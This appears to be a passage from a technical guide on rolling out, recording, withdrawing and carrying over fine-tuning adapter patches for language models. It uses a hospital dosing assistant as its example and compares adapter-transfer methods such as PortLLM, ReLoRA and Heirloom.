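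The next step is to release the patch to a small share of users. If the hospital's assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, a 1% release covers 100 of them. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would take ten days on average to appear, and the hospital would need 30 days to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. With a 10% release, it would need three days to be equally sure. The first stage therefore mainly catches common faults, and a pharmacist should check any replies that could be dangerous.

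Each release needs a record of the exact base model, the active patches and their strengths, the system prompt, the documents available to the search step and the serving software's settings. Otherwise nobody can restore the earlier system or work out what changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed where the provider allows it, and regularly asking a few "canary" questions to detect changes in the model's usual behaviour.

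A separate adapter is easier to withdraw than a merged one, because subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the original weights after rounding. In the earlier BF16 example, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 left it at 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.9961, so the weight ends up below its original value. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the unmerged model.

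Withdrawing a patch also brings back the fault it corrected. The hospital should therefore have a temporary instruction ready for the system prompt.

### Why an old adapter may fail on a new model

Providers of hosted models retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), so developers may soon have to replace the one they use. The paper recommends treating each move to a new model as a separate release.

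An adapter responds to particular directions in the base model's internal vectors, and a new model may represent the same question with a different vector. Suppose the talvoxine patch responds to the direction (1, 0), and the question produces that vector in the old model. If the question produces (0.6, 0.8) in the new model, the patch makes only 60% of its correction. The probability of "40" is 91% instead of 99%, assuming the two models are otherwise alike. The patch may also respond to questions that did not trigger it before.

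Sometimes the old adapter does not fit the new base model at all. For example, an adapter trained on Qwen3-1.7B does not fit Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers instead of 28 and uses a different type of attention in three-quarters of them.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, compared adapters for successive versions of two models. The attention layers behaved similarly in both versions, but the feed-forward layers differed considerably. This probably makes patches to facts harder to move to a new version, because feed-forward layers seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge.

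### PortLLM and later methods

PortLLM, from Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, is the simplest way to carry a patch over. It adds the old adapter's weight change Δ to the updated model's weights W′, with no further training:

W″ = W′ + Δ

Khan and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with Mistral-7B. The copied adapters scored at most 1.04 points below retrained ones and sometimes did better. On one task, copying took about 30 seconds of GPU time, compared with 41 hours for training. But Khan and colleagues simulated the model updates by training the same model further on a single dataset. Copying adapters to updates released by the models' own developers has given mixed results, as the table shows.

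| Update | Test | Old model with adapter | New model, adapter copied | New model, adapter retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, simulated update (Khan) | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B, simulated update (Khan) | GSM8K, mathematics | 34.0% | 41.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (Gu) | GSM8K, mathematics | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (Gu) | HumanEval, programming | 62.8% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
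| InternLM2 to InternLM2.5 (Gu) | GSM8K, mathematics | 74.4% | 39.5% | 79.6% |

All of these adapters add skills, so none of the results shows how well a correction to a fault would carry over.

Khan and colleagues argue that copying works because the old and retrained adapters differ very little. They found that the difference was about 136 times smaller than the patched model's weights. But the entire change an adapter makes to the weights is also tiny compared with the weights themselves, so this comparison does not show that the two adapters are alike.

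Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, found that copying the weight changes from full fine-tuning works best between closely related models. They tested this across five stages in the training of one OLMo 2 model. The final stage scored 65.5% on GSM8K. Adding changes from the stage just before raised this to 77.1%, while adding changes from the earliest stage lowered it to 19.6%. They also improved Llama 3.1's Turkish with changes made for Llama 3.0. However, Aharon and colleagues found that a mismatched adapter did severe damage between the same two Llama versions, so copying can fail even between closely related models.

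Later methods add some training. Gu and colleagues prepare an adapter for updates by randomly switching off parts of the feed-forward layers during training, so that the adapter relies less on what those layers store. Their adapter for Qwen2 scored 84.6% on GSM8K when copied to Qwen2.5, almost as high as a retrained adapter. On BoolQ it scored 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for the retrained one. A patch for a single dose probably has to rely on stored facts more than an adapter for mathematics does, so it may gain less from this method.

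*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the changes in the base model, then trains the result. The choice of weights made a large difference in a test of sorting newsgroup posts, where an equal mix scored 35.6% and the best mix 77.2%. The full method made adapters ready for use up to 8.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with. This would help a company with 2,000 adapters, which might need 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them all at four GPU-hours each.

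*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trains a new adapter on the old model's answers instead of copying the old adapter's weights. The adapters in the study learned how individual users tag films. The old model, with its adapter, assigns a probability to each possible tag for up to 128 stored film descriptions, and the new adapter learns to match those probabilities. In an update from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same design, copying the adapter lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The new method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and made 13% wrong. In three updates that changed the model's design, it kept average accuracy no more than about two points below the old level.

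The new adapter also tends to copy the old model's mistakes, so this method is most useful when the developer no longer has the correct answers, for example because it had to delete patients' data.

*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert adapters between different model families without data or training. Chen and colleagues tested a different conversion method, which they had to implement themselves for their models. The converted adapter tagged 8.9% of films correctly, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. If a developer still has a patch's training examples, retraining is usually safer than any of these methods, and it may take only minutes for a small patch.

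### Apple's adapters

Adapters can depend closely on a model version. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells app developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the training toolkit, because each toolkit version matches particular operating system releases. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB. Apple recommends first trying better prompts or giving the model access to outside tools, partly because developers have to retrain adapters after system updates.

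The last toolkit does not work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for a new one in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. A reply in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit* suggests Core AI, a newer framework, for customisation. A company that depends on patches for someone else's model should therefore keep its examples and tests in a form it can use elsewhere.

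### When to retire a patch

When a new base model arrives, the developer should first run each patch's tests on the new model without the patch. If the model passes them all, the developer can retire the patch, since keeping it would risk side effects for no benefit. The tests should cover more than the reported cases, because the new model might give the correct dose in English and the wrong one in Spanish. Developers should keep the old patch file for as long as they might need to return to the old base model.

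A company that trains its own models can make a patch unnecessary by adding the patch's examples to the next model's training data. A thousand talvoxine examples contain about 200,000 tokens, which would have little influence among the trillions used in initial training but would probably have more in later fine-tuning. But Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can damage other answers, so it may help if the initial training data also includes documents that state the correct dose. A hospital that uses another company's model can send that company its examples after removing patients' details.

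The developer should keep the patch's held-out test out of the training data and continue running it after retiring the patch. GPT-5.1 lost some of the gains that OpenAI had made in sensitive conversations a month earlier, and a later model could lose the talvoxine correction in the same way. The developer should also check the patch's examples one last time for outdated doses before training the new model on them, because switching off an adapter won't remove an error from that model.
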